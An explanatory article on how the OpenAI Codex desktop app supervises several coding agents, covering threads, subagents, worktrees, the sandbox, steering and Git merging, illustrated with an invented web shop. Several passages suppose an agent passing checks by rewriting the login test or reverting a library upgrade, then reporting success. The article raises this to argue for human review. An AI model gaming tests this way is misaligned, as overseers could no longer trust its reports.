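# How the OpenAI Codex desktop app supervises multiple long-running agents

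## What the Codex app is and what it was built to do

The Codex app is a desktop program from OpenAI for running several AI coding agents at once and checking what they produce. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it finishes a task or someone stops it. OpenAI calls its coding agent Codex. Before the app, programmers could use Codex in a terminal (the Codex CLI), in a panel inside a code editor (the IDE extension) or on OpenAI's machines (Codex cloud). The app came out for macOS on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. In July 2026 it became the new ChatGPT desktop app, in which Codex keeps its own view and history, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

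### Why OpenAI built it

*Introducing the Codex app* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, says that models could now carry out long, complex tasks from start to finish, and that developers had begun giving several agents work that could last hours, days or even weeks. The main difficulty had therefore shifted from what agents can do to how people direct, supervise and collaborate with them. OpenAI considered a new program necessary because code editors and terminals "are not built to support this way of working".

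OpenAI offered no user study or measurement to support that last claim, and its own account somewhat weakens it, since the developers it describes were already running several agents with the old tools. The claim is more convincing if it is about keeping track of the agents. A terminal shows one session as a single scroll of text. Someone can run agents in five terminal windows, but then has to remember what each one is doing, which one has stopped to ask a question, and whether two are editing the same file.

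The Codex app, which OpenAI released in February, is mostly a new arrangement of windows, folders and queues around an existing agent. Ten days before the release, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) that the same core program runs underneath every version of Codex. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a few days of preview access, similarly described the app in *Introducing the Codex app* (Willison, 2026) as "a nice UI over the capabilities of the Codex CLI agent", with proper support for skills and scheduled tasks added. The question is how far the new arrangement helps the person supervising the agents.

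OpenAI also hoped the app would win momentum and customers from its rivals, Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI launches Codex app to gain ground in AI coding race*. One rival, Anthropic, had released Claude Cowork, a similar app for people who do not write software, in January. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, saw the new app as a possible way for Codex to reach beyond software engineers, who had been its main users. OpenAI expects this because, it argues, code controls everything on a computer, so an agent that writes code well can also collect and analyse information and produce documents.

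### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness. The harness sends text to the model, reads the output, and carries out any actions it specifies. The actions available to the model are called tools. Codex's most important tool runs commands on the computer, much as a person would in a terminal. Other tools update a task plan or search the web.

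Take an invented example. A small company has a website with a login page, and its programmers have written a test for that page: a short program that enters a correct email address and password and checks that the site lets the visitor in. One morning the test fails. Someone opens Codex and types, "The login test is failing. Find out why and fix it." The work might then run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do without permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. The model replies with a request to run the test. The harness runs it and gets an error: the site rejected the address Ana@example.com.
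2. The harness adds that error to the text and sends everything to the model again. The model now requests the file that contains the login code, and the harness reads it and adds its contents too.
3. With the code in view, the model produces a diagnosis. The site stores every address in small letters but compares it with whatever the visitor typed, capitals included. The model requests an edit to one line, and the harness makes it.
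4. The model requests the test again. This time it passes. The model requests nothing further and writes a message to the user: the login code now ignores capital letters in email addresses, and the test passes.

In each pass, the agent reads what is there, acts, observes the result and uses it to continue. Bolin calls everything between the user's message and the agent's closing message a "turn", and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. The user can then reply, which starts another turn in the same conversation. OpenAI calls the whole conversation a thread.

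Two features of this loop matter for supervision. The text grows with every pass because the harness adds new results to what the model has already received. The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window, and a long task can fill it.

The other is that a turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message. Usually that means it has finished, but the message may be a question for the user. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the work is right. In the login example, an agent could also have removed the failure by rewriting the test so that it no longer used a capital letter, and it might still have reported, accurately, that the test passes. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users to include steps for reproducing a problem and validating the result, because Codex does better work when it can check itself. Those steps help, but someone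 still has to review the changes.

### How programmers keep track of changes

Programmers look at changes using Git, a free program that records the history of a set of files. The Codex app relies heavily on Git, so describing the app requires a few Git terms. The definitions here follow the glossary from GitHub, a website where many teams store their code.

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. The login page, its test and the rest of the company's website would probably sit in one repository. A commit is a saved change or group of changes, stored with who made it, when, and usually a short note on what it does. Because Git keeps earlier commits, a team can go back to the code as it was before a faulty change.

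A branch is a parallel version of the repository. The company's live website might come from a branch named "main", while the login repair happens on a second branch, where a mistake doesn't affect visitors. Merging applies the changes from one branch to another.

A diff shows what somebody added and removed, line by line. For the login repair it could be as short as this, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

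```
- if typed_email == stored_email:
+ if typed_email.lower() == stored_email:
```

A reader who knows the language can in a few seconds judge this and see whether the agent changed the test. Agents can also produce diffs of two thousand lines across forty files, which can't be reviewed that quickly.

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared repository. Colleagues can read the diff, comment on it, and approve it or request revisions before the merge. Teams used pull requests to review one another's work long before agents wrote code, so they can review an agent's changes the same way.

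A Git merge conflict arises when two people change the same line of a file in different ways, or when one edits a file that the other deletes. Someone then has to decide which version to keep. Agents working in parallel can create the same conflicts. If they share a single folder, they can interfere with each other even before their work is merged, since one agent may edit a file while another is testing it.

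### The parts of the design

In the app, a project is a folder on the user's computer, usually a repository, and threads are listed under the project they belong to. The person repairing the login page could open a second thread for a "forgot my password" page and a third to update the help text, then switch between them. A worktree gives a thread its own working copy of the repository, so that the login repair and the password page do not overwrite each other. Skills are folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent uses for a particular kind of job, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Automations run a saved prompt on a schedule and put the results in a queue for the user to read. The sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. By default, according to OpenAI, an agent may edit files only in the folder or branch where it is working, and must ask before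 running a command that needs more access, such as to the network. The app displays the agent's diff inside the thread, where the user can comment on it or open the files in an editor to change them.

Most of these parts address the same problem, a person's limited attention. With worktrees, one agent's half-finished edits need not interrupt another's work. The sandbox allows some actions to run without asking the person each time. The review display and the queue collect what the person still has to judge, but they do not make judging it any faster.

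### Two meanings of "multiple agents"

In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "supervising coordinated teams of agents". This can mean two quite different arrangements, and the February app offered mainly one.

In that arrangement, the user starts several threads, each with its own agent, task and conversation. The agents report to the user, who has to coordinate them and make their work fit together where needed. For example, the agent repairing the login page receives nothing from the agent writing the help text unless the user passes it along.

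In the other arrangement, an agent starts subagents and gives each a part of its own task. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the example of a user who wants a pull request reviewed on six points, including security, bugs and maintainability. The main agent starts one subagent per point, waits for all six, and combines their findings into a single reply. This is meant to save time and, as OpenAI explains, to keep the main conversation uncluttered, because test logs and exploratory notes stay in the subagents' threads and only summaries come back. It uses more computation, because every subagent queries the model and runs tools separately.

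Subagents became a standard part of the app only after launch. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* shows that sessions in the terminal version first became able to start other conversations and send them messages in January 2026. *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026) records the general release of subagents on 16 March, after some weeks in which users had to turn the feature on themselves. In the spring, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI had added an "Ultra" setting for eligible accounts that lets the main agent hand suitable work to subagents on its own initiative.

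A user who runs six separate threads has six results to read and possibly six sets of changes to merge. With six subagents, the user reads only one combined reply, but the main agent has already chosen what to include, so the user has to open a subagent's thread to see what it did. OpenAI recommends using subagents first for tasks that mostly involve reading, and taking more care when several write code at once, since their edits can conflict.

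### The launch

When the app launched, Codex ran on GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had introduced this model in December 2025 as a version of its general model GPT-5.2 tuned for agentic coding, with improvements in long tasks and large code changes. According to Nolan, OpenAI recommended it for programming and the ordinary GPT-5.2 for analysis and writing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the app to this model. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI launches new Mac app for powerful AI agent* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model could do "extremely complex things", and traces the app to a realisation that the existing interfaces were holding the model back. GPT-5.3-Codex followed within days of the app's launch.

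Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu could use the app from the first day. For a limited time, which Altman put at two months, OpenAI also opened Codex to the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and doubled the usage limits on the other plans. Windows users waited a month. Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said this was because Windows has fewer built-in mechanisms for confining a program, so solid sandboxing took longer to build.

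OpenAI said at launch that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month and that overall usage had doubled since mid-December. Both figures predate the app and cover Codex in all its forms. Altman reported more than 200,000 downloads of the app on its first day (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Codex Gains Early Traction as OpenAI Pushes Agent-Led Coding*). By 4 March, the app had passed one million downloads and Codex had 1.6 million users, according to *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026). In July, when the app merged into ChatGPT, OpenAI said that more than five million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for work outside software development (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026).

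It is hard to tell what caused the growth, because a new model, free access and doubled limits all arrived within days of the app, and any of them could have attracted users. The figures also count only downloads and users, so they don't show how many people ever ran two agents at the same time.

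## How a person starts, follows and redirects several agents

Suppose that the company with the failing login test runs a web shop and keeps all its code in one repository. Its programmer has three jobs to hand out and starts a thread for each:

- The login thread repairs the failing test.
- The export thread adds a button that downloads the shop's orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open.
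- The upgrade thread moves the shop to a new version of a library, a piece of ready-made code that the shop uses to add up and round prices.

The login repair touches nothing that the other jobs need. The export and the upgrade both change `orders.py`, which contains the shop's order code. The export agent has to add a function that collects the orders, and the upgrade agent has to rewrite the lines that call the old version of the library.

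### Choosing a project and writing the prompt

OpenAI's getting-started guide, *Codex app*, lists four steps: install the app, sign in, select a project folder and send a message. People who have used Codex in a terminal or code editor will find their earlier projects in the app. The choice of project also affects which files the sandbox covers, so OpenAI's *Codex app features* recommends splitting a repository that contains several separate apps into several projects. The web shop is a single app, so its three threads can share one project. Since April 2026, users have also been able to start a thread without a project, for research or planning that doesn't begin with code.

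Next comes the prompt. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends four parts: the goal, the context (which files, documents or error messages matter), the constraints, and a "done when" condition that should hold before the task counts as complete. For the export thread, the programmer might write:

```
Goal: Add a button to the orders page that downloads all orders as CSV.
Context: The page is in orders_page.py. Order totals come from orders.py.
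Constraints: Add no new libraries. Do not change how totals are calculated.
Done when: A new test exports three sample orders and finds the right
totals in the file, and all the existing tests still pass.
```

The last part matters most when nobody is watching. A user who is watching can look at a half-finished export and type "the totals are missing". Without that feedback or a stated condition, the agent has to infer what would satisfy the user. If the condition is stated, the agent can run the test and keep working if it fails. The condition also gives the user something definite to check an hour later.

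That thread's prompt also needs a constraint that the login test stays unchanged, because an agent could make the test pass by rewriting it. OpenAI calls the four parts "a good default" but doesn't report how much they help. It says that agents often get strong results from imperfect prompts, and that clear prompts make results more reliable, especially in large codebases or when more is at stake.

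Some facts apply to all three threads, such as the command that runs the shop's tests. The programmer can put these in AGENTS.md, a file Codex loads automatically when it works in the repository. OpenAI suggests covering how to build and test the project, the team's conventions, and how to verify that work is done. It also advises keeping the file short and adding rules only after an agent has repeated a mistake.

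### Planning before editing

The upgrade is harder to specify because the programmer doesn't yet know what the new version of the library will break. For complex or ambiguous tasks like this, OpenAI recommends plan mode, which the user turns on by typing `/plan` or pressing Shift+Tab. The agent then reads the relevant code, asks clarifying questions and proposes a plan before it changes the code. Someone with only a rough idea can also ask the agent to interview them and challenge their assumptions.

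In the web shop, the upgrade agent might ask whether old invoices must keep their old rounding. Its plan would probably list `orders.py` among the files to change. The programmer knows that the export thread needs the same file and can deal with the overlap before either agent edits anything. The upgrade agent can't see this overlap because its thread contains nothing about the export.

Planning takes up the programmer's time at the start, and an agent that has asked a question makes no progress until someone answers. Planning is still worthwhile for the upgrade, but it would add little to the login repair, because that task is small and the failing test already defines it.

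### Choosing where a thread runs

When starting a thread, the user selects one of three modes:

| Mode | Files the agent edits | Computer that runs the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The user's own working copy | The user's |
| Worktree | A separate working copy in another folder | The user's |
| Cloud | A copy of the repository from GitHub | OpenAI's |

Local suits the login repair because the programmer can see the changes at once in the files they already have open. OpenAI's *Codex*, a collection of the product's documentation, advises people to have no uncommitted changes in Git before they hand over work, so that they can easily isolate or undo the agent's changes.

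The export and upgrade threads each get a worktree. OpenAI warns against letting two threads modify the same files, and in Local mode both agents would edit the same copy of `orders.py`. Worktrees avoid that, but someone still has to combine the two versions afterwards.

The programmer could send the upgrade to the cloud instead. They would first have to push the code to GitHub so that OpenAI's machine could clone it. A cloud task continues while the user's computer is asleep, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, whereas Local and Worktree threads depend on that computer.

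### What the app shows while agents work

After sending the login prompt, the programmer can open a new thread and send the next one without waiting. In a screenshot that Willison published on launch day in February, a sidebar lists threads under their project folders, each with a short title and an age such as "3h" or "1d". The open thread fills the rest of the window with the user's request, the agent's brief notes on what it is about to do, and a closing message that lists the files it made. The user can type follow-up requests in a box below.

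The list in that picture shows nothing else about each thread, although all of them may have finished by then. This matters because a stopped thread may be waiting for an answer. By default, the app notifies users when a task completes or needs approval while they are in another program. They can turn notifications off or have them appear even when the app is in front.

OpenAI added more signals over the following months. According to its release notes, in late February the thread list gained badges showing the state of each thread's pull request (draft, open, merged or closed), and scrolling and navigation in long conversations improved. The next update fixed a bug that could stop a thread's display from updating while the agent was replying, which a user could have mistaken for a stuck agent. In June the command menu, a searchable list that opens from the keyboard, gained a section for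 unread chats, with the most recently updated one already selected. OpenAI also reduced the number of unread notifications from threads still pursuing a long-running goal. These aids matter more to someone with twenty threads than to someone with three, because it is harder to find the one that has just stopped.

The app has had a task sidebar since April for a closer look at one thread. While the agent works, the sidebar can show the plan, the sources used, any documents produced and a summary. A user can also move a thread into its own small window and keep it on top of other programs, for example next to a browser showing the page the agent is changing.

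These displays report activity, and the agent writes most of the text in them. They can show that the login agent has stopped and reported that it is done, but the programmer has to read the changes to learn whether the repair is right. OpenAI's feature guide doesn't describe a view that compares threads. The programmer would have to compare the file lists in the export and upgrade threads, or remember what each task involves, to discover that both agents are changing `orders.py`.

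### Correcting or stopping an agent

The simplest way to intervene is to wait until the agent finishes and send another prompt in the same thread. The agent still has the earlier conversation, so a prompt like "use semicolons instead of commas" is enough for the export thread.

Waiting is wasteful if the agent has started in the wrong direction. Suppose the programmer opens the export thread and sees that the agent is building its own calculation of order totals. They can steer it by sending a message that it receives during its current turn, such as "Use the totals function in orders.py." They can also queue a message for the agent to receive after the turn ends, which suits an extra request that shouldn't disturb work already going well. By June, iPhone app users could choose whether follow-ups steer or queue by default, and the desktop app now has separate Queue and Steer buttons.

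Steering changes what the agent does next, but edits it has already made stay in the files until reversed. Since October, the app has kept the interrupted reply above the user's correction and put the revised reply below it, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A programmer who returns later can see what the agent was doing before the correction.

In November OpenAI fixed a bug in the terminal version of Codex that could prevent a steering message from reaching the agent if the user had just switched back to a long-running chat. Losing a correction this way is worse than not sending one, because the user believes the agent has received it.

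When a user only wants to check on progress, OpenAI recommends a side chat, a separate conversation where they can ask for a recap or an explanation without interrupting the main task.

The user can also cancel a turn. This doesn't delete the thread, and a new prompt resumes it. For example, if the upgrade agent starts replacing the library with a different one, the programmer can stop it, discard the edits and continue in the same thread with a tighter constraint. Stopping an agent also makes sense when two tasks clash, as the export and upgrade do, and one should wait for the other.

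### Following threads from a phone

Users originally had to be at the computer to do any of this. In May 2026 OpenAI let them connect the ChatGPT phone app to a Mac running the Codex app, and later that month to a Windows computer. The agent still runs on that computer with the same files, settings and login details, but the user can start and steer threads, answer approval requests and review results from the phone. According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), remote control became generally available on every ChatGPT plan on 25 June, with a QR code to pair the devices.

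OpenAI then brought much of what the desktop app offered to the iPhone app. By the end of June, the iPhone app had clearer status indicators for running threads, queued prompts and subagents, and users could comment on individual changed lines. In June OpenAI also fixed a bug that showed subagents in the main task list as if the user had started them, which would have made it harder to see how many tasks were under way.

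Remote control mainly helps someone with several threads by letting them answer an agent's question while away from their desk. From a train, the programmer could tell the upgrade agent to keep the old rounding for past invoices. Reading a long set of changes on a small screen is less practical. Remote control still relies on the computer at the other end, whereas a thread running in the cloud does not.

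### Who coordinates the agents

OpenAI's launch announcement mentions neither subagents nor messages from one thread to another. Its phrase "coordinated teams of agents" suggests that the agents coordinate with each other, but the rest of the announcement doesn't support that reading. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Codex coding app to Mac* is at least one news report that read it that way, describing assistants that "can work together".

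In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Is there a built in way to have agent threads communicate?*, one user had started building their own tool to let threads communicate. Another replied that agents and subagents were high on the list of requested features and that OpenAI was working on them.

A programmer using the February app could handle the clash over `orders.py` in a few ways. They could hold back the export until the upgrade was finished, and lose the time saved by running both at once. They could wait for the upgrade agent's plan and copy the new function names into the export prompt. Or they could let both agents run and sort out the result. Git flags conflicting edits to the same lines, but if the export agent has added, elsewhere in the file, a function that uses one of the library's old function names, the two sets of changes merge without a warning. The export then fails when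 someone uses it or runs its test.

Subagents, which became generally available on 16 March, let an agent do some of the coordination. In January, according to OpenAI's changelog, an agent in the terminal version could already give another agent a preset role, interrupt it with a message and wait for several agents to finish.

OpenAI advises users to say how to divide the work when they ask for subagents, whether to wait for all of them, and what each should return. In the upgrade thread the programmer might write: "Start three subagents. One lists every place where we call the library, one reads the library's release notes for changes that affect us, and one finds out which of our tests cover prices. Wait for all three, then summarise." If a subagent goes wrong, the user can ask the main agent to redirect or stop it.

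Codex comes with an "explorer" subagent for reading code, a "worker" for making changes and a general-purpose default. Willison found the difference between the worker and the default unclear. Users can also define their own subagents in a short file with a name, a description and instructions. The file can assign a particular model or restrict the subagent to reading. By default, up to six agent threads can be open at once, and subagents cannot start further subagents. OpenAI advises most users to keep the restriction on subagents starting others, because a broad instruction could otherwise make agents keep starting more agents, increasing costs and delays.

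Even within the limits, subagents use extra tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for model use. OpenAI gives no figure for the increase. In the example, if two subagents both need to read `orders.py`, each would use tokens to read it. Users can offset part of the cost by giving simple reading tasks to a smaller model.

Subagents coordinate work inside one thread, so they don't solve the problem with `orders.py`. The three in the upgrade thread report to the upgrade agent and have no information about the export thread. The programmer could instead give both jobs to one main agent. That agent would have information about the overlap, but it would also determine how much of each job to report.

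In late May, almost four months after launch, OpenAI added "thread coordination" for local projects and worktrees, including separate background threads when the user explicitly requests them. This brought the app closer to how it was described at launch. It is unclear from the release notes whether an agent would notice a clash that nobody had mentioned, so it is still a good idea for the programmer to warn both the export agent and the upgrade agent about `orders.py`.

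## How each agent gets its own copy of the code

At the web shop, the export and upgrade threads each have their own worktree because both jobs change `orders.py`. In a shared folder, the two agents would be editing the same copy of that file.

One agent could overwrite the other's edits. Suppose the export agent reads `orders.py` and prepares a new version of the whole file. Meanwhile, the upgrade agent rewrites the line that adds up prices. When the export agent saves its version, the old line replaces the upgrade agent's edit. Git can't restore the edit because nobody had committed it.

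One agent's half-finished work can disrupt another agent even when nothing gets lost. The upgrade agent might switch the file to the new library first and correct the function calls a few minutes later. If the export agent runs the shop's tests in between, they fail for a reason unrelated to the export. The export agent may then spend time diagnosing the failure, or restore the old library to make the tests pass.

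The programmer would also struggle to review the result. The app's review display shows every uncommitted change in a folder, whoever made it, so the changes from both jobs would appear in one diff.

### What a worktree is

A repository's folder normally contains the project's files and a hidden folder called `.git`, which holds the commits and branches. A worktree is another folder with its own copy of the files, connected to the same `.git`. Git's manual calls the original folder the "main working tree" and each added one a "linked working tree". OpenAI calls the original the local checkout.

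Editing `orders.py` in one worktree does not change the copy in another. The worktrees share the same history, though, so a commit made in one is immediately available from all of them.

A full clone, a second copy of the entire repository, would separate the agents just as well, but it has its own history. Someone would have to transfer commits between the clones, and in an old project the history can take up more space than the current files. Worktrees save space by sharing one history. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Worktree Lifecycle*, calls a new worktree "essentially free" on file systems such as Apple's APFS, which can copy a file without duplicating its data. This is optimistic, as each worktree has its own project files, installed libraries and build caches. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, written around the app's launch, warns that these can use a lot of disk space.

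### From the prompt to a working copy

The app creates a worktree when the user starts a thread:

1. Below the prompt box, the programmer selects Worktree. They can also select a setup script for the app to run in the new folder.
2. They choose a starting branch. This can be `main`, another branch, or the branch they are on now together with their uncommitted changes.
3. They send the prompt. The app creates the worktree inside `$CODEX_HOME/worktrees`, where `CODEX_HOME` stands for the folder in which Codex keeps its own data, normally `~/.codex`. The files come from the latest commit on the chosen branch. If the programmer chose to include uncommitted changes, the app applies those as well.
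4. The agent starts work in the new folder.

The starting branch matters here because the login agent is editing the local checkout at the same time. If the programmer includes uncommitted changes, the export task starts with an unfinished login fix, which will later appear in the export's diff. Starting from `main` avoids this. Someone halfway through redesigning the orders page would start from the redesign instead, since the export button has to fit it.

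A programmer could do roughly the same by hand from the shop's folder, with folder names simplified here:

```
git worktree add --detach ~/.codex/worktrees/export main
git worktree add --detach ~/.codex/worktrees/upgrade main
```

Users of the terminal version of Codex had to create worktrees by hand or with a script until OpenAI added worktree creation to it in September (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026*).

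The `--detach` option in those commands creates what Git calls a "detached HEAD". HEAD is Git's marker for what a folder has checked out. It usually points to a branch, which is essentially a label on a commit. When someone commits, Git moves that label to the new commit. A detached HEAD points directly to a commit, so committing doesn't move any branch label. Zakaria, a cloud architect, demonstrates the difference by checking the Git status of both folders. Git reports "HEAD (no branch)" for the agent's worktree, while the local checkout is still on `main`.

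OpenAI chose this state so that Codex can create many worktrees without filling the repository with unwanted branches. But a commit made there belongs to no branch, so it is easy to lose track of. Someone who wants to keep the work should put it on a branch.

The agent's edits will often still be uncommitted when it finishes. According to OpenAI's March documentation, the default sandbox makes `.git` read-only, including the shared `.git` folder that a worktree points to, so the agent needs permission to commit. The restriction also protects the other threads, because the history is the only part of the repository that all the worktrees share.

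### Why Git allows a branch in only one place

Suppose the programmer likes the export and creates a branch called `export` in its worktree. They then go to the local checkout, where their usual tools are, and try to switch to that branch. Git stops them:

```
fatal: 'export' is already used by worktree at
'/Users/ana/.codex/worktrees/export'
```

Without this rule, people could lose work. If both folders had `export` checked out and the programmer made a commit in the worktree, the `export` label would move to the new commit, but the files in the local checkout would stay as they were. Compared with that commit, the local checkout would look as if someone had deleted the new export code, and a commit made from there could really delete it.

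By default, Git also won't create a worktree on a branch that is already checked out in another worktree. Detached worktrees avoid this restriction, so the export and upgrade can both start from the latest commit on `main` while the local checkout stays on `main`.

The programmer can clear the error by switching the worktree to a different branch or letting the app move the work. The error can also appear when the programmer has done nothing unusual. In April, Vaughan described a reported fault in which the app left behind a temporary worktree that was using `main`, so the user couldn't switch back to their main branch. The fix was to run `git worktree list` to find the leftover folder and `git worktree remove` to delete it.

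### Bringing the work back

When the export agent finishes, its changes are in a folder that the programmer may never have opened. The app offers two ways to continue.

The programmer can stay in the worktree and click "Create branch here" to turn the detached state into a normal branch. They can then commit, push the branch to GitHub and open a pull request. OpenAI recommends staying in the worktree when it has everything needed to check the result.

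Otherwise they can bring the changes to the local checkout. This suits someone who wants to read the code in their usual editor, or who can run only one copy of their program at a time.

The version of the app released on 2 February did this with a button called "Sync with local". The user chose a direction, to or from the local checkout, and one of two methods:

- **Overwrite** made the destination match the source, including its commit history.
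- **Apply** worked out what had changed in the source since the last commit the two had in common, and added those changes to the destination without replacing its history.

In the web shop, overwriting the local checkout with the export's files would remove the login repair if it is still uncommitted there. Apply would add the export alongside the repair. OpenAI suggested Overwrite for a different situation, when leftovers from testing an earlier worktree get in the way of the next one.

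Sync moved code but not the conversation. At launch, a user who wanted to continue a thread in another folder had to start a new thread there and repeat the prompt. The new agent would have no record of what the earlier one had tried.

OpenAI renamed Sync to Handoff in version 26.203. The app's version numbers appear to follow the calendar, which would date this change to 3 February, the day after the launch. A month later, in version 26.303, OpenAI made the more important change of letting programmers move a thread between Local and Worktree. Since then the conversation and the code have moved together. Each thread also keeps its worktree, so the programmer can bring the export into the local checkout, try the button, and send the thread back to the same folder for more work.

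Handoff also works in the other direction. If a programmer started the upgrade in Local and now needs that folder for something urgent, they can move the thread to a worktree and let the agent continue there.

The March documentation no longer mentions Overwrite and Apply. Codex now carries out the Git steps itself. This spares people a choice many would find hard, but they also know less about what will happen to changes already in the destination. It is still sensible to commit the login repair before handing the export to Local.

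According to *Codex Thread Handoff* (Vaughan, 2026), users also became able to hand a thread from one computer to another on 18 June. The programmer could plan the upgrade on a laptop and then move the thread to a more powerful machine for a long test run. Codex sends the code, including uncommitted changes, and puts it in a separate worktree on the second computer, so any work already there stays unchanged. The second computer must already have the same repository saved as a project. A handoff interrupts a reply in progress, so it is better to wait until the turn ends. In July, users could not yet hand threads to Codex cloud this way.

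### Files that Git leaves out

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, but most projects also depend on untracked files. A file called `.gitignore` lists what Git should leave out of the history, typically downloaded libraries, files the computer can rebuild and files that contain passwords. The web shop might keep its database password in an ignored file named `.env`.

The export agent's new folder has no `.env`, and if the shop stores its libraries inside the project folder, those are missing too. The agent can edit `orders.py`, but the tests may not run. If they don't, the agent can't meet the "done when" condition in its prompt, so it may stop and ask, or finish without having checked anything.

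OpenAI's answer is the setup script, part of what the app calls a local environment. The app runs it automatically when it creates a worktree for a new thread. For the shop, which is written in Python, one line might be enough:

```
pip install -r requirements.txt
```

The setup script installs the libraries that the project lists. Codex stores the configuration in a `.codex` folder inside the project, so a team can commit it and share it. People can write separate versions of the script for macOS, Windows and Linux. By June, iPhone users could also choose a branch, create a worktree and run its setup script when they started a thread from the phone.

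A script can install libraries, but it can't invent a password. By July, according to Vaughan, there was a simpler way to supply ignored files. The programmer adds a file called `.worktreeinclude` to the top folder of the repository and lists the ignored files that new worktrees need:

```
.env
config/local.yaml
```

Codex then copies them into each new local worktree. It doesn't replace existing files, and it skips symbolic links, which are files that point to another file.

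Ignored files also stay behind during a handoff. Vaughan presents this as a deliberate measure to stop secrets from spreading. OpenAI explains that Handoff uses Git operations to move threads between Local and Worktree, and those operations leave out ignored files. If the export agent has produced a sample spreadsheet and `.gitignore` excludes spreadsheets, the programmer who hands the thread to Local will find the code there but not the sample.

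Vaughan's April guide describes a reported setup failure in repositories whose main branch has a name other than `main`, such as `master`. The app looked for `main` and stopped with an error.

### Cleanup and snapshots

Every thread that uses a worktree leaves a folder behind, and scheduled runs can create many more. The app therefore deletes old worktrees, and OpenAI has changed the rules for deleting them since launch.

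OpenAI's launch documentation listed "more than 4 days old" and "more than 10 worktrees" among the conditions under which the app would *never* delete a worktree. Both make more sense as reasons to delete one, so the list was probably garbled, and it is hard to tell how the app used these figures.

In late February OpenAI added a setting for how many worktrees to keep, and in early March it added a switch to turn off automatic deletion. The March documentation says the default is to keep the 15 most recent worktrees. In August, *Codex CLI Desktop Integration Patterns* (Vaughan, 2026) still gave the default as about 15.

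Under the March rules, the app deletes a worktree when the user archives its thread or when the number of worktrees exceeds the limit. It keeps worktrees whose thread is still running or belongs to a pinned conversation, as well as permanent worktrees, which users create from a project's menu for long-running work. Several threads can use one permanent worktree, but they then share a folder, so the problems of lost edits and half-finished work return.

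The app saves a snapshot of the work before deleting a worktree that it created for a thread. If the programmer reopens the export thread a month later, the app offers to restore the work. This makes the limit fairly safe for people who forget to commit. The snapshot may not include ignored files, though, so it is safer to copy the sample spreadsheet somewhere else before archiving the thread.

### Merging the export and the upgrade

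So far the worktrees have kept the two jobs apart. The shop needs both of them in one program. Before either agent started, `orders.py` looked like this:

```
import pricelib

def order_total(order):
    return pricelib.add(order.prices)

def order_label(order):
    return f"Order {order.number}"
```

The first line loads the price library. The function `order_total` uses it to add up the prices in one order, and `order_label` produces a heading such as "Order 118".

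The new version of the library has a new name, `pricelib2`, and its adding function is called `total` instead of `add`. The upgrade agent changes two lines:

```
-import pricelib
+import pricelib2 as pricelib

-    return pricelib.add(order.prices)
+    return pricelib.total(order.prices)
```

The words `as pricelib` let the rest of the file go on using the old, shorter name.

The export agent, in its own worktree, adds `import csv` at the top of the file to load Python's CSV tools. At the bottom, it adds a function that writes the orders to a CSV file and gets each total from `order_total`.

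Both agents report that their tests pass. The programmer gives the upgrade a branch and commits it:

```
cd ~/.codex/worktrees/upgrade
git switch -c upgrade
git add -A
git commit -m "Move to the new price library"
```

They do the same for the export, with `export` as the branch name. Then they return to the local checkout, where the login repair is finished and committed, and merge both branches into `main`:

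```
cd ~/shop
git merge upgrade
git merge export
```

The upgrade merges without trouble. The export doesn't:

```
Auto-merging orders.py
CONFLICT (content): Merge conflict in orders.py
Automatic merge failed; fix conflicts and then commit the result.
```

When the programmer opens `orders.py`, the top of the file contains both versions:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
import pricelib2 as pricelib
=======
import csv
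import pricelib
>>>>>>> export
```

The part above the row of equals signs comes from `main`, which now includes the upgrade, and the part below comes from the export. The export agent only added a line directly above the one that loads the price library, but Git also reports a conflict when two edits touch neighbouring lines.

Neither version is right. The upper one lacks the CSV tools, and the lower one brings back the old library, which has no function called `total`, so every order total in the shop would fail. The programmer has to combine them:

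```
import csv
import pricelib2 as pricelib
```

That takes half a minute for someone who knows what both jobs were for. Git at least stops and shows where the problem is.

Now change one detail. Suppose the export agent had put its CSV code in `orders_page.py`, so that `orders.py` didn't need the `import csv` line. The only thing it adds to `orders.py` is a function at the bottom of the file, for a last row in the spreadsheet with the sum of all orders:

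```
def grand_total(orders):
    return pricelib.add([order_total(o) for o in orders])
```

This time the two agents' edits are several lines apart, and Git merges them without complaint. Then someone clicks the new button:

```
AttributeError: module 'pricelib2' has no attribute 'add'
```

The new function uses `add`, which the upgrade removed from the shop. Git compares lines of text without checking which functions exist or where they are called, so it reported no problem.

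Both agents had also reported their test results accurately. The export's worktree still had the old library, so `add` worked, and the upgrade's worktree had no `grand_total` to fail. Only a test run on the merged code can find the fault, so the programmer has to remember to run one or have a system that tests every merge automatically.

### Whether agents can work "without conflicts"

Worktrees keep agents in the same repository from overwriting each other's edits or seeing each other's half-finished code. At launch, OpenAI promoted them as a way for several agents to work without conflicts, but they only postpone integration, so conflicts can still arise when the agents' work is merged.

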